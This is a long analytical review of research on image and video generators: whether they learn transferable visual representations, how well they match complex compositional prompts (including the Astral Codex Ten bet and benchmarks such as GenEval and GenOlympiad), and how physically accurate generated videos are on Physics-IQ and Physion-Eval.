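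It is less clear how much of this applies to current generators, because the networks were small and their pictures were tiny. Most leading generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. When Kamb and Ganguli tried their formula on a network with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only memorises. The network often seemed to turn the patchwork into a coherent object on a smoother background. Large areas of colour account for much of the variation in pixel values, and a bird and a bird-coloured blur might differ in only a small share of it. An r² of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that patches explain 77% of what makes the picture recognisable.

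Later work also suggests that patches are only part of the explanation. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) compares the patch account with a proposal by Lukoianov and colleagues that novelty comes from the statistics of the training data. Models trained on only 1,000 images made fairly realistic pictures that matched none of those images, and neither account alone could explain the results. The paper argues that novelty depends on how the data and the network's design interact.

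*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) describes an experiment on Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model that uses attention throughout. At each step, the researchers compared the network's normal output with its output when each part of the picture could draw only on nearby parts. The difference between the two depended on how much noise remained, which is consistent with the idea that facts about the whole scene connect distant parts of an image. The experiment doesn't establish this directly, but one would expect such a result if larger generators represent more than patches.

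### Retraining an image generator to analyse pictures

The best evidence that a generator's representations can serve other tasks comes from retraining generators to analyse pictures. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) continued training Nano Banana Pro, then Google's leading image generator, on its original data mixed with a very small proportion of visual-task examples. They called the result Vision Banana.

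Vision Banana gives all its answers as pictures. To find a skateboard, a user supplies a photograph and asks for the skateboard in pure yellow, and a simple program then collects the yellow pixels. Distances also become colours. The team first converted a distance of d metres into a number between 0 and 1:

f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻².

An object 1 metre away gets a value of about 0.17, and one 10 metres away gets 0.75. Each value corresponds to a point on a fixed path through the possible colours, from black to white, so a program can convert every pixel's colour back into metres. In one informal test on a phone photograph, Vision Banana estimated a distance of 13.71 metres, and the distance measured on Google Maps was 12.87 metres.

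Four of the tests involved segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an object or category. The scores run from 0 to 100 and mostly reflect how well the marked area overlaps the correct one. Some competing models were trained on data from the same benchmark, which usually gives a large advantage.

| Task | Vision Banana | Best rival without the benchmark's training data | Best listed model trained on the benchmark's data |
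|---|---|---|---|
| Label every pixel in street scenes (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 (SegMan-L) |
| Find an object from a description (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.8 (X-SAM) |
| Find an object from a question that needs reasoning (ReasonSeg) | 79.3, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.0 (LISA) |
| Mark each separate object of a kind (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 (SAM 3 with Llama 3.2) |

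SAM 3 is a specialist segmentation model from Meta. On all four tests, Vision Banana beat the best rival that had no in-domain training, though by only 0.4 points on RefCOCOg. On three of the four, it was well behind models that had trained on the benchmark's own data.

Depth estimation is usually scored by the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within about 25% of the true one. Vision Banana averaged 0.929 on four benchmarks, against 0.918 for Depth Anything 3, a specialist depth model. All its depth training came from computer-generated scenes, and unlike Depth Anything 3, it used no information about the camera. But on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, it scored only 0.643, against 0.840 for UniK3D, another specialist.

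The extra training didn't noticeably harm the pictures. Vision Banana won 53.5% of human comparisons with Nano Banana Pro for generating images from text and 47.8% for editing. Gabeur and colleagues concluded that the original generator already had the necessary representations and that the extra training mainly taught it how to format its answers. That is plausible given how little task data they added, but they did not give the same extra training to a comparable network that had never learned to generate images.

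### How much a language model could explain

An alternative explanation is that Vision Banana's abilities came from a language model. It used a separate Gemini model on two of the segmentation tests. On one of them, ReasonSeg, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each question into a plain description of the object. SAM 3 used the same Gemini model, so comparing it with Vision Banana is reasonably fair.

Gemini's help mattered more on SA-Co/Gold, where most questions are about objects that are not in the picture. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first classified each object as present or absent, and Vision Banana marked only those classified as present. The overall score is roughly the product of a score for how well objects are marked and a score for telling whether they are present. Vision Banana's system scored 56.0 for marking and 0.84 for presence, while OWLv2 scored 42.0 and 0.57. With OWLv2's presence score,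 Vision Banana would have scored only about 56.0 × 0.57, or 32, overall. DINO-X, another rival, scored 55.2 for marking but only 0.38 for presence. Much of Vision Banana's large lead on this test therefore came from Gemini.

No separate model helped with street scenes, RefCOCOg or depth. But Nano Banana Pro, officially named Gemini 3 Pro Image, is itself a version of a language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) states that the generator "is based on Gemini 3 Pro", a model that processes both text and images. Vision Banana may therefore have inherited some of its visual knowledge from training to interpret pictures rather than from training to make them.

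Two comparisons offer some evidence on whether making convincing images requires understanding them, but neither settles it. Gemini 2.5 alone scored 13.0 on SA-Co/Gold, against 47.5 for Vision Banana with its helper. Most of that gap comes from Gemini 2.5's very low score for presence (0.29). The gap was smaller on the quality of the marked areas alone, at 46.1 against 56.0. Gemini 2.5 is also older than the model behind Nano Banana Pro.

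The other comparison is with DepthLM-7B, which adapts a model that processes images and text to estimate depth. Its average over four benchmarks was 0.855, close to Vision Banana's 0.865. But DepthLM-7B had trained on one of the four, nuScenes, which was also Vision Banana's weakest. On the other three, which were new to both models, DepthLM-7B averaged 0.851 and Vision Banana 0.939. A model can evidently learn a good deal about depth without learning to generate images. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that image generation explains Vision Banana's higher average.

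Vision Banana shows that a strong image generator can have representations useful for many visual tasks, but it doesn't show that learning to generate images produced them. A cleaner experiment would give Gemini 3 Pro the same extra training before and after it learned to generate images, and compare the results.

### The same approach with a video generator

*Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) avoids much of this problem. It describes GenCeption, a system built from the open text-to-video model WAN 2.1. Language still plays a part, because WAN 2.1 has a text encoder to process descriptions, but its main network is a video diffusion model and not a version of a general-purpose assistant.

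GenCeption takes a clean video and a text instruction, such as a request for depth, and runs the network once instead of removing noise over many steps. It outputs another video, in which brightness might represent distance. Most of the extra training data came from 7,500 computer-generated videos of people, made by combining 800 digital human models with 200 recorded motions.

After training on about 8,000 videos, GenCeption estimated depth with an average error of 7.1% of the true distance on three benchmarks. D4RT, a specialist model trained on about a million videos, had an error of 8.2%. VGGT-Ω, trained on about three million, did slightly better than GenCeption, with an error of 6.7%. GenCeption did better than VGGT-Ω on Sintel, an animated film, but worse on the two benchmarks with real scenes.

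It also did well at finding objects in videos from descriptions of how they move. It scored 70.0 on the MeViS benchmark, against 57.5 for SAM 3 used with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The training data for this task included videos from MeViS, which makes the lead less impressive. A fairer comparison may be with ReferEverything, an earlier system built on the same video generator, which scored 60.3.

Unlike Gabeur's team, Wang and colleagues also compared networks with other kinds of initial training, giving them all the same 7,500 videos. VideoMAE V2 had learned to fill in hidden parts of videos, and V-JEPA had learned to predict the features of hidden parts instead of their pixels.

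| Initial network | Size (parameters) | Average depth error |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | 0.281 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 0.6 billion | 0.175 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1 billion | 0.154 |
| WAN 2.1 | 1.3 billion | 0.122 |
| WAN 2.1 | 14 billion | 0.093 |

The most useful comparison is between the larger version of VideoMAE V2 and the smaller version of WAN 2.1, which are similar in size. WAN 2.1, the video generator, had an error about a fifth lower. A network with no initial training hardly improved, so the 7,500 videos alone were not enough for it to learn the task. GenCeption also worked on animals and robots, although nearly all the videos it was trained on showed people.

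These results are good evidence that learning to generate videos taught WAN 2.1 something about depth. They are weaker evidence that generation is better than other kinds of training, because the networks also differed in how much video they were originally trained on and whether they were trained on text. VideoMAE V2 learned by filling in hidden pixels, which is also a limited form of generation, so its results do not count against the general idea. Wang and colleagues call the comparison suggestive. Some tasks were also harder to add than others. When they trained one network on all the tasks together, its estimates of people's joint positions became much worse.

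### Whether better pictures mean more understanding

Vision Banana and GenCeption support the claim that training to generate pictures can teach a network about the visual world, GenCeption more clearly. Neither study tested whether a generator with a better quality score has learned more, which people assume when they treat better images as a sign of better AI.

An image-quality score can improve without any improvement in the model's understanding. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID by choosing which of StyleGAN2's faces to include, without changing the generator. A model can also gain an ability that its pictures don't reveal. Vision Banana's pictures were about as good as Nano Banana Pro's, yet only Vision Banana had learned to give depth estimates in a form that researchers could score.

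Knowledge about images can nonetheless make a generator better. *REGLUE Your Latents with Global and Local Semantics for Entangled Diffusion* (2025) reports that a generator improved when it was trained to match the features of a network that had already learned to analyse images. In one comparison, matching the features of small patches lowered FID from 25.7 to 15.5, and adding features of the whole image lowered it only to 15.2. This supports the idea that representing what is in a picture helps a generator to draw it. But FID can also improve without better representations, for example through a better decoder.

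*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) compared generation with understanding more directly. It proposed that AI models can be better at producing expert-looking work than at understanding it, whereas people usually have to understand something before they can produce it. West and colleagues tested understanding by asking models to choose the right answer from several candidates and to answer questions about work that a model had generated.

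With language models, the same system both wrote answers and chose between them. On 10 of 13 sets of tasks, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing the right one. The gap grew when the wrong answers were more plausible. In one task based on summaries of news articles, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time when the wrong answers were obviously unrelated, but only 19% when they were subtly wrong.

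The tests with images are much weaker evidence about generators, because one system made the pictures and others were tested on understanding them. Midjourney made the pictures, CLIP and OpenCLIP chose between them, and BLIP-2, BingChat and Bard answered questions about them. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 100% to about 69% when the wrong pictures were similar to the right one, but this is evidence about OpenCLIP, not about what Midjourney had learned. West and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that an average person could not make pictures as good as Midjourney's. This is surely true, but it reflects people's skill at painting as much as their understanding.

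A unified model both generates images and answers questions about them, so researchers can test the two abilities in one system. Hendrycks and colleagues found that one such model, GPT-5, was much better at generating images than at visual reasoning. But one model is not enough to establish a general relationship between the two abilities, and people will disagree about which visual tasks show understanding. For example, Vision Banana's strong results in depth estimation and segmentation do not show that it could mentally rotate a shape.

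To find out whether image quality indicates understanding, researchers would need to compare many generators. They could rank a dozen by how realistic people find their pictures, give each the same small amount of extra training on depth and segmentation, and check whether the higher-ranked generators learned those tasks better. They would also have to account for the size of each network and the amount of its training data.

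With the same extra training, the larger version of WAN 2.1 estimated depth more accurately than the smaller one. It presumably makes better videos too, as expected if video quality and understanding rise together. But its greater size could have improved both, and two versions of one model are too few to tell whether video quality adds any information beyond size.

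## Whether images match complex descriptions

A generated image can look like a photograph and still show the wrong scene. The DeWeese laboratory at Berkeley devised a prompt that makes such errors easy to spot: a red cone on top of a grey cube on top of a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. A generator that swaps the colours of the cone and the cube beneath it has failed, even if the shadows look realistic. The prompt tests compositionality, the ability to combine known objects, attributes and relations correctly in new arrangements.

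The scene has four places to fill: top, middle, bottom and nearby. The four colours can be arranged in 24 ways, and the shapes in 12 ways because two of them are cubes. The same colours and shapes therefore make 24 × 12 = 288 different scenes, all of which could look realistic. A generator that treated the prompt as an unordered list of words would draw the right one about once in 288 attempts. FID would not detect the problem, because its calculation does not use the prompt.

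In 2022, Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI output, said that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 acted like a "bag-of-words model" of this kind. Milder versions of the fault lasted much longer. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) noted that generators that could produce visually impressive images often drew the wrong number of objects or gave them the wrong colours.

### A three-year bet on five pictures

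In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained that DALL-E 2 could not combine the parts of a scene correctly. He guessed that "a slightly better language model would solve most of" these problems within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that the failures came from the lack of "an actual internal world model". Vitor thought a real solution might be as hard as building general intelligence, and the two bet $100 on it.

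Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms of the bet. On June 1, 2025, Alexander would choose the best image generator available and make ten images for each of five prompts. He would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements. Robots could replace the people in the prompts, because some generators refused to draw people.

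In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory because he judged that Google's Imagen had matched three of the five descriptions, with robots in place of people. He credited Parti, another Google model, with two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion with none. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI asked his professional evaluators to judge the Imagen pictures. They accepted only one. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the robot did not look much like a farmer. Alexander agreed to wait for the deadline.

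| Scene | Imagen, September 2022 (Alexander / Surge) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander, with Gwern's agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes / Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | Yes / No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art of a child in a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Yes / No | No | Yes | Yes |
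| Stained glass of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key | No / No | No | No | Yes |
| 3D render of an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick | No / No | No | No | Yes |

The images were hard to judge throughout. Prediction market users had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%, and some were furious when Surge AI ruled that DALL-E 3 and Midjourney had both failed. A LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave similar images three. Even in 2025, Gwern had to decide whether the basketball was red, and accepted that it was because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

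The terms were also lenient. A generator that drew each scene correctly only 7% of the time would have had a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of at least one success in ten attempts, and so roughly even odds of winning. GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, which was far better than it needed to do. But a generator with a true success rate of 55% would do the same about one time in twenty, so the result does not rule out frequent failures.

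### Known prompts and new ones

Alexander took the result as evidence that ordinary scaling was closing the gap. In his view, models progress from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and people call it "real understanding" when the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. He pointed out that critics had repeatedly named tasks they said AI could not do without understanding, and that larger or better-trained models had then done them.

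The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and developers could have made extra training examples to fix those particular failures. Marcus also argued that a few successes reveal little about how a system works, because different mechanisms can produce the same output.

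Marcus supported this with a new prompt for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. GPT-4o failed four times in a row and misread its own pictures when he asked what was wrong with them. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Two weeks earlier, Marcus had tested Google's Imagen 4 in *Image generation*. It failed the DeWeese blocks prompt and could not label the parts of a bicycle or draw a watch showing 3:20. It also failed all four times he asked for a horse riding an astronaut. These results show that one leading product was unreliable, but not that every system of the time was. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten gave ChatGPT a reworded blocks prompt, asking for a purple sphere on a red prism on a blue cube, with a white cylinder nearby. ChatGPT drew this correctly,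 and also drew a horse riding a cowboy. It can't have memorised the answer to a new prompt, but two successes are a very small sample.

Ernest Davis made a more systematic comparison in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025). He repeated 17 prompts that he had given ChatGPT eight months earlier, allowing three attempts at each and describing the errors after every failure. The number of prompts ChatGPT could not satisfy fell from 11 to 4. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and label the part of a ladder that people stand on, but it still could not draw a bicycle with an intact chain and no wheels. It also failed the one new prompt Davis added, for a bicycle with both pedals visible. This failure fits Marcus's suspicion about familiar prompts, but Davis had chosen the prompt because pedals had just caused trouble.

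Alexander himself found that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. He expected the problem to disappear once systems could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and then continue.

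Alexander and Marcus each argued from a handful of prompts. Alexander's were fixed in advance, but they were also public. Marcus used new prompts, but they came from someone looking for failures. Determining how general the ability is requires many new prompts and a consistent way to score the resulting images.

### Benchmarks old and new

GenEval, from 2023, was the standard test for several years. It has 553 short prompts about the number, colour and position of objects, and an object-detection network scores the images. *DraCo* (2025) reports that SDXL, a 2023 generator, scored 0.98 for drawing a single object but only 0.15 for placing two objects correctly and 0.23 for giving each its own colour. Recent models score about 0.90 overall.

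That is close to saturation, and the remaining errors are often mistakes by the automatic judge. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, argue that a fixed automatic judge becomes less reliable as generators change. For recent models, GenEval's scores differ from human judgment by as much as 17.7%. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked 227 images that GenEval had marked as failures and judged that 190 satisfied the prompt. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) adds that researchers have reused GenEval so heavily that developers may have tuned models to it.

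*ImagenWorld* (Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,600 requests, 100 for each combination of six tasks and six subjects. The tasks include making a picture from text, editing one, and combining several reference pictures. Three people rated each result for relevance to the prompt, visual appeal, coherence and visible flaws. The 14 models tested all date from 2025 or earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged about 0.78 for artworks and photorealistic images, but about 0.55 for screenshots and information graphics. Common errors included pie charts whose percentages did not add up to 100 and receipts with the wrong total.

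These ratings also measure visual appeal separately from accuracy. When generating images from text alone, Qwen-Image and GPT-Image-1 both scored 0.92 for visual appeal, but Qwen-Image scored 0.82 for relevance and GPT-Image-1 scored 0.90.

*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 4,000 prompts, half in Chinese and half in English. Half the prompts cover general scenes, and half ask for text in the image. For general scenes, an AI model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each image. A second model scores the overall match from 1 to 10. Visual appeal has a separate scale from 0 to 5. The text score is higher when the image includes all the requested characters and no others.

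| Model | Checklist | Overall match (1–10) | Visual appeal (0–5) | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.97 | 8.95 | 2.84 | 0.56 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.96 | 8.74 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.97 | 8.71 | 2.77 | 0.49 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.93 | 7.91 | 2.69 | 0.58 |
| Z-Image | 0.92 | 7.65 | 2.44 | 0.55 |
| GLM-Image | 0.86 | 6.23 | 2.58 | 0.78 |

The three models that match descriptions best also make the most attractive images, so the two qualities tend to go together. The exceptions are lower in the rankings, where GLM-Image makes better-looking images than Z-Image but matches descriptions much less well.

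A checklist score of 0.97 is an average over separate details. The checklist has nearly 18,000 questions, or about nine for each general prompt. If errors were independent, a model with this score would get every detail right in only 0.97⁹, or about 76%, of its pictures. Counting and negation remain the weakest abilities. Models also draw objects as they usually look even when the prompt says otherwise. For example, GPT-Image-2 drew a yellow-green tennis ball when asked for a white one.

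*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is the hardest recent test. Its 801 prompts have strict requirements that a program can check, such as a compass needle pointing at the setting sun, or 23 dice that add up to 131. An AI model marks the relevant objects in the picture, and the program counts or measures them. The program's verdicts matched people's on 95.3% of questions. Nano Banana Pro scored best, meeting every requirement in 23.9% of the tasks. GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 14.9%, although its pictures scored higher for visual appeal. Hu and colleagues chose prompts that are difficult for current models, so these figures greatly understate success on ordinary requests, but they support Marcus's prediction that failures would remain easy to find.

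### Clocks, blocks and labels in late 2026

Image models have improved unevenly at drawing clocks that show a requested time. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 20 current models for pictures of three clocks. When the prompt gave no time, 69% of the pictures had all three clocks at 10:10, the time nearly always shown in watch advertisements. When the prompt asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in digits, 34% of the pictures had all three clocks right.

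That average combines very different results from individual models. Seedream 5 Pro and two versions of GPT-Image-2.5 got every picture right, while 11 of the 20 models got none right, including Nano Banana Pro, even though it leads GenOlympiad. Across all the pictures, 43% of individual clocks were correct. If mistakes had fallen at random, only 0.43³, or 8%, of the pictures would have had three correct clocks. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found that Flux.2 still drew 10:10 in 48% of 1,000 clocks, even though the requested times varied.

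Simple arrangements like the DeWeese blocks are probably close to solved for the best systems. GPT-Image-2 passed 97% of the checks on WeGenBench prompts that involve spatial relations, and it did equally well at giving each object its own attributes. But on GenOlympiad's harder spatial tasks, which test perspective and three-dimensional structure, no image generator passed more than 18.4%.

Image models have also become better at labeling. In 2025, ChatGPT could label a bicycle's wheels when Davis asked it to. Models still often fail to draw diagrams that combine many labels with exact structure. Nano Banana Pro passed 41.5% of GenOlympiad's text tasks and 25.6% of those involving notations such as circuit diagrams, molecules and sheet music.

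### Why systems improved

Better captions are one reason image models now match complex descriptions more closely. Text-to-image models learn from pictures paired with captions. If a photograph of one block on top of another is captioned "my son's new toys", a model can't learn from that pair what "on top of" means. Developers can replace such captions with detailed ones written by another model, or make pictures whose contents they already know. Sani and colleagues attribute Qwen-Image's ability to render text to synthetic training examples full of writing that became more complex as training went on.

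Another reason is stronger text encoders. An encoder turns the prompt into the numbers that guide image generation. If it produces nearly the same numbers for "a horse riding an astronaut" and "an astronaut riding a horse", the rest of the system can't distinguish the two prompts. Encoders taken from large language models are better at representing who does what to whom.

Many systems now also use a language model to plan the picture. For the GenOlympiad dice, a language model can calculate that sixteen sixes and seven fives make 131, and put those numbers in the prompt. The image generator then has to draw the dice but not do the arithmetic. Hu and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 without changing the image generator.

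| Type of task | Passed with original prompts | Passed with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations left to the system | 6.5% | 55.8% |
| Text | 30.4% | 62.2% |
| Consistency across the picture | 9.8% | 27.2% |
| Physical consistency | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4% | 12.5% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Planning helps less when the prompt already specifies what to draw. On WeGenBench, the version of HunyuanImage 3.0 that reasons before drawing scored 8.32 for overall match, compared with 8.26 for the version that doesn't. The gain was larger for prompts about particular cultures, where the checklist score rose from 0.86 to 0.94, presumably because the reasoning added facts missing from the prompt. Planning can also do harm. Liang and colleagues found that systems that expand prompts tend to add text nobody requested. This helps explain GPT-Image-2's low text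 score, since it drew 85% of the requested characters but only 52% of the characters it drew were correct.

A language model can also check the picture before the user receives it. Suppose a generator gets a scene right 30% of the time. If it makes four versions and a perfect checker picks the best, the user gets a correct picture 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), although the generator itself has not improved. Real checkers are less reliable. When Hu and colleagues asked an AI model whether a picture met the difficult requirements, it agreed with people 68.4% of the time. Having it first mark the relevant objects and lines raised agreement to 91.5%.

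### What the language model contributes

Matching a complex description is better evidence of general capability than photorealism. The face generators of 2018 made near-photographic portraits without processing any language. But a system can't reliably draw 23 dice that add up to 131 unless it has some way to do the sum. A system that can plan many such pictures can probably use the same skills for other work.

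But most of that kind of success comes from the language model. GPT-Image-2.5's score more than doubled when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its prompts, though the generator itself hadn't changed. A specialised prompt rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, barely changed the score (15.1%), so the gain depended on which model did the rewriting. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew by writing code, scored 40.5%, higher than any image generator. Someone who saw only the pictures might have mistaken these differences for progress in image generation. They are evidence about general capability, but testing the language model directly on arithmetic or planning would give the same information with less noise.

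Alexander's 2022 guess that a better language model would solve most of the problems now looks largely right. Vitor's view that the problem required something close to general intelligence also looks more plausible than the bet's result suggests, because image generators began to handle the hardest prompts when developers brought in the most general models they had.

Outsiders often can't separate the contributions of a system's parts this clearly, because companies rarely disclose how their commercial systems process a prompt, and in some systems one network both plans and draws the image. The best test is to change one part and keep the other fixed, as Hu and colleagues did.

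How well an image matches its description still depends partly on the image generator. Rewriting the prompts did not improve spatial and 3D reasoning. Cazzaniga also tried describing the exact position of each clock hand in words, as a careful planner might, and 30% of the pictures were fully correct, no better than with digits. Adding a simple drawing of the clocks raised this to 75%. With the drawing, Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 went from none of nine pictures correct to all nine, so it could draw the hands correctly but could not work out their positions from words.

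## Physical accuracy and usefulness to agents

A generated video can show objects moving incorrectly even when every frame could pass for a photograph. A clock's hands might move at the wrong speed, or the clock might not fall when someone knocks it off the wall. For a robot that uses generated video to choose its actions, these errors matter more than poor lighting or a blurred background.

### Rival views of video models

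In its February 2024 report on the video generator Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators*, OpenAI called scaling up such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". It pointed to clips in which a man left bite marks in a burger, but acknowledged that Sora got many basic interactions wrong, such as glass breaking.

Such claims usually rest on the idea that good prediction requires knowledge. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this view with juice poured into a glass of water, where a model would need some grasp of how the colour will spread to predict the next frame. The paper also gives the sceptics' reply, that a model trained only on videos never learns what its own actions would cause and may reproduce common patterns from its training data without learning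 the laws behind them.

Google DeepMind makes a more practical case for its Genie models, arguing that agents can train in the worlds the models generate. Researchers can test this claim by counting how often the agents succeed.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected within days of Sora's announcement that generating realistic videos does not show that a model understands the physical world. A generator succeeds if it produces any of the many plausible videos for a prompt. A model used for control has to predict the result of a particular action in a particular situation, which leaves far fewer right answers. LeCun also thought it wasteful to predict every pixel. A driver needs to know whether the lorry ahead will brake, but not how each leaf beside the road will move. His preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of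 the future that leaves out such details.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, compared 200 works on world models with what conventional simulators offer. In their view, current world models sample likely visual patterns rather than solve physical equations. A physics engine can output a cup's position and weight at any moment. Of the 163 papers that presented a working system, only six included a way to look up such information while the system was running.

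### Comparing generated videos with filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues tested physical accuracy by filming experiments and having video models continue the footage. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, covers 66 scenarios in mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism. In one, a row of dominoes falls towards a rubber duck that interrupts the chain. Three fixed cameras recorded each scenario twice, for a total of 396 videos.

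Each video lasts eight seconds. Most models receive a written description and either the first three seconds or only the last frame of them, and then generate the next five seconds. A program marks which parts of the picture move and compares them with the real film. The simplest measure is

overlap = (area that moves in both videos) / (area that moves in either video).

Suppose 300 small squares of the picture move in the film, 300 move in the generated video, and 150 move in both. The overlap is 150 out of the 450 squares that move in at least one of them, or 0.33. Because two recordings of the same experiment never match exactly, the benchmark counts their average overlap, 0.678, as a perfect result, so an overlap of 0.33 earns about half marks. Two stricter measures also account for when things move and how much, and a fourth compares individual pixels.

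In January 2025 the best of eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5 out of 100. Some failed videos looked excellent frame by frame. In one experiment a burning match goes into a glass of water. Runway's Gen-3 continued the scene with a candle that appeared from nowhere and was lit by the match.

To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model that can process video, pairs of real and generated clips and asked it to pick the generated one. Sora's clips were the hardest to detect. Gemini identified them correctly only 55.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for Gen-3, the next hardest. Yet Sora had the lowest physics score, at 10.0. Across the eight models, those with more realistic clips tended to have slightly lower physics scores (r = −0.46), but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.249).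 If realism and physics scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about a quarter of the time.

Motamed and colleagues concluded that visual realism does not imply physical understanding. The match and candle examples almost establish this on their own, and the correlation adds less support than it seems to. It is probably negative mostly because of Sora, which often cut to a different shot although the instructions asked for a fixed camera. A cut changes nearly every part of the picture, so it greatly reduces the overlap without revealing much about physics.

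### The 2026 audit

Physics-IQ became a standard test, and in June 2026 Rädsch, Asano and colleagues published an audit of it, *Physics-IQ Verified*. They refined 57.6% of the samples. Some descriptions were vague or wrong, and some videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They also adapted the wording of the prompts to each model, specified a locked camera more explicitly, and weighted every experiment equally in the total.

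| Model | Score on the original benchmark | Score on the verified benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Four of the 15 possible pairs among the six models changed order. Rädsch and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.46, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no correlation. The ranking therefore depended heavily on details of the test, but every model remained far below 100, the score that a second take of the same experiment would earn.

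Sora 2 was the most sensitive to prompt wording. On the original scoring, better prompts alone raised its score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. The first Sora's score of 10.0, which strongly influenced the correlation from January 2025, may have had the same cause. Sora 2's score also changed over time. With the original prompts, it scored 42.8 in October 2025, soon after its release, but by April 2026 the score for the product of the same name had fallen by more than two-thirds. A forecaster would have judged the state of video generation very differently depending on which of these two scores they used.

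The highest published score on the original benchmark at the time of the audit was 62.6, more than double the best from January 2025. Yuan and colleagues achieved it by steering a video generator with a predictive model while it ran. Their work draws on V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's design, so the two approaches can evidently be combined. Physical accuracy can improve a good deal when developers aim for it. But several teams now use Physics-IQ to develop their methods, and some optimise for it directly, so part of the rise may not carry over to other physical events.

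### Mistakes that people find

Physics-IQ can also penalise a video that is physically plausible but differs from the real footage. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, relied on human judgment instead. They gave five video models the opening frame and a caption for each of 2,486 real clips of clear physical events, such as cutting or pouring. Two annotators with science or engineering degrees examined each generated video, and a senior annotator settled disagreements.

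The annotators found at least one physical error in 83.3% of the videos that showed events from an onlooker's position and in 93.5% of the first-person videos. In one of the onlooker videos, a piece of melting ice grew larger. The ranking of the models depended on the viewpoint. Kling 2.5 did best on onlooker videos, with errors in 73.8%, but 96.4% of its first-person videos had errors. The open model Wan 2.2 did best on first-person videos, with errors in 83.5%.

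These rates apply to scenes chosen because the physics is easy to see, and a single error was enough to count a video as faulty. The annotators could also replay clips in slow motion. The figures don't mean that nine out of ten generated videos would look impossible to a casual viewer.

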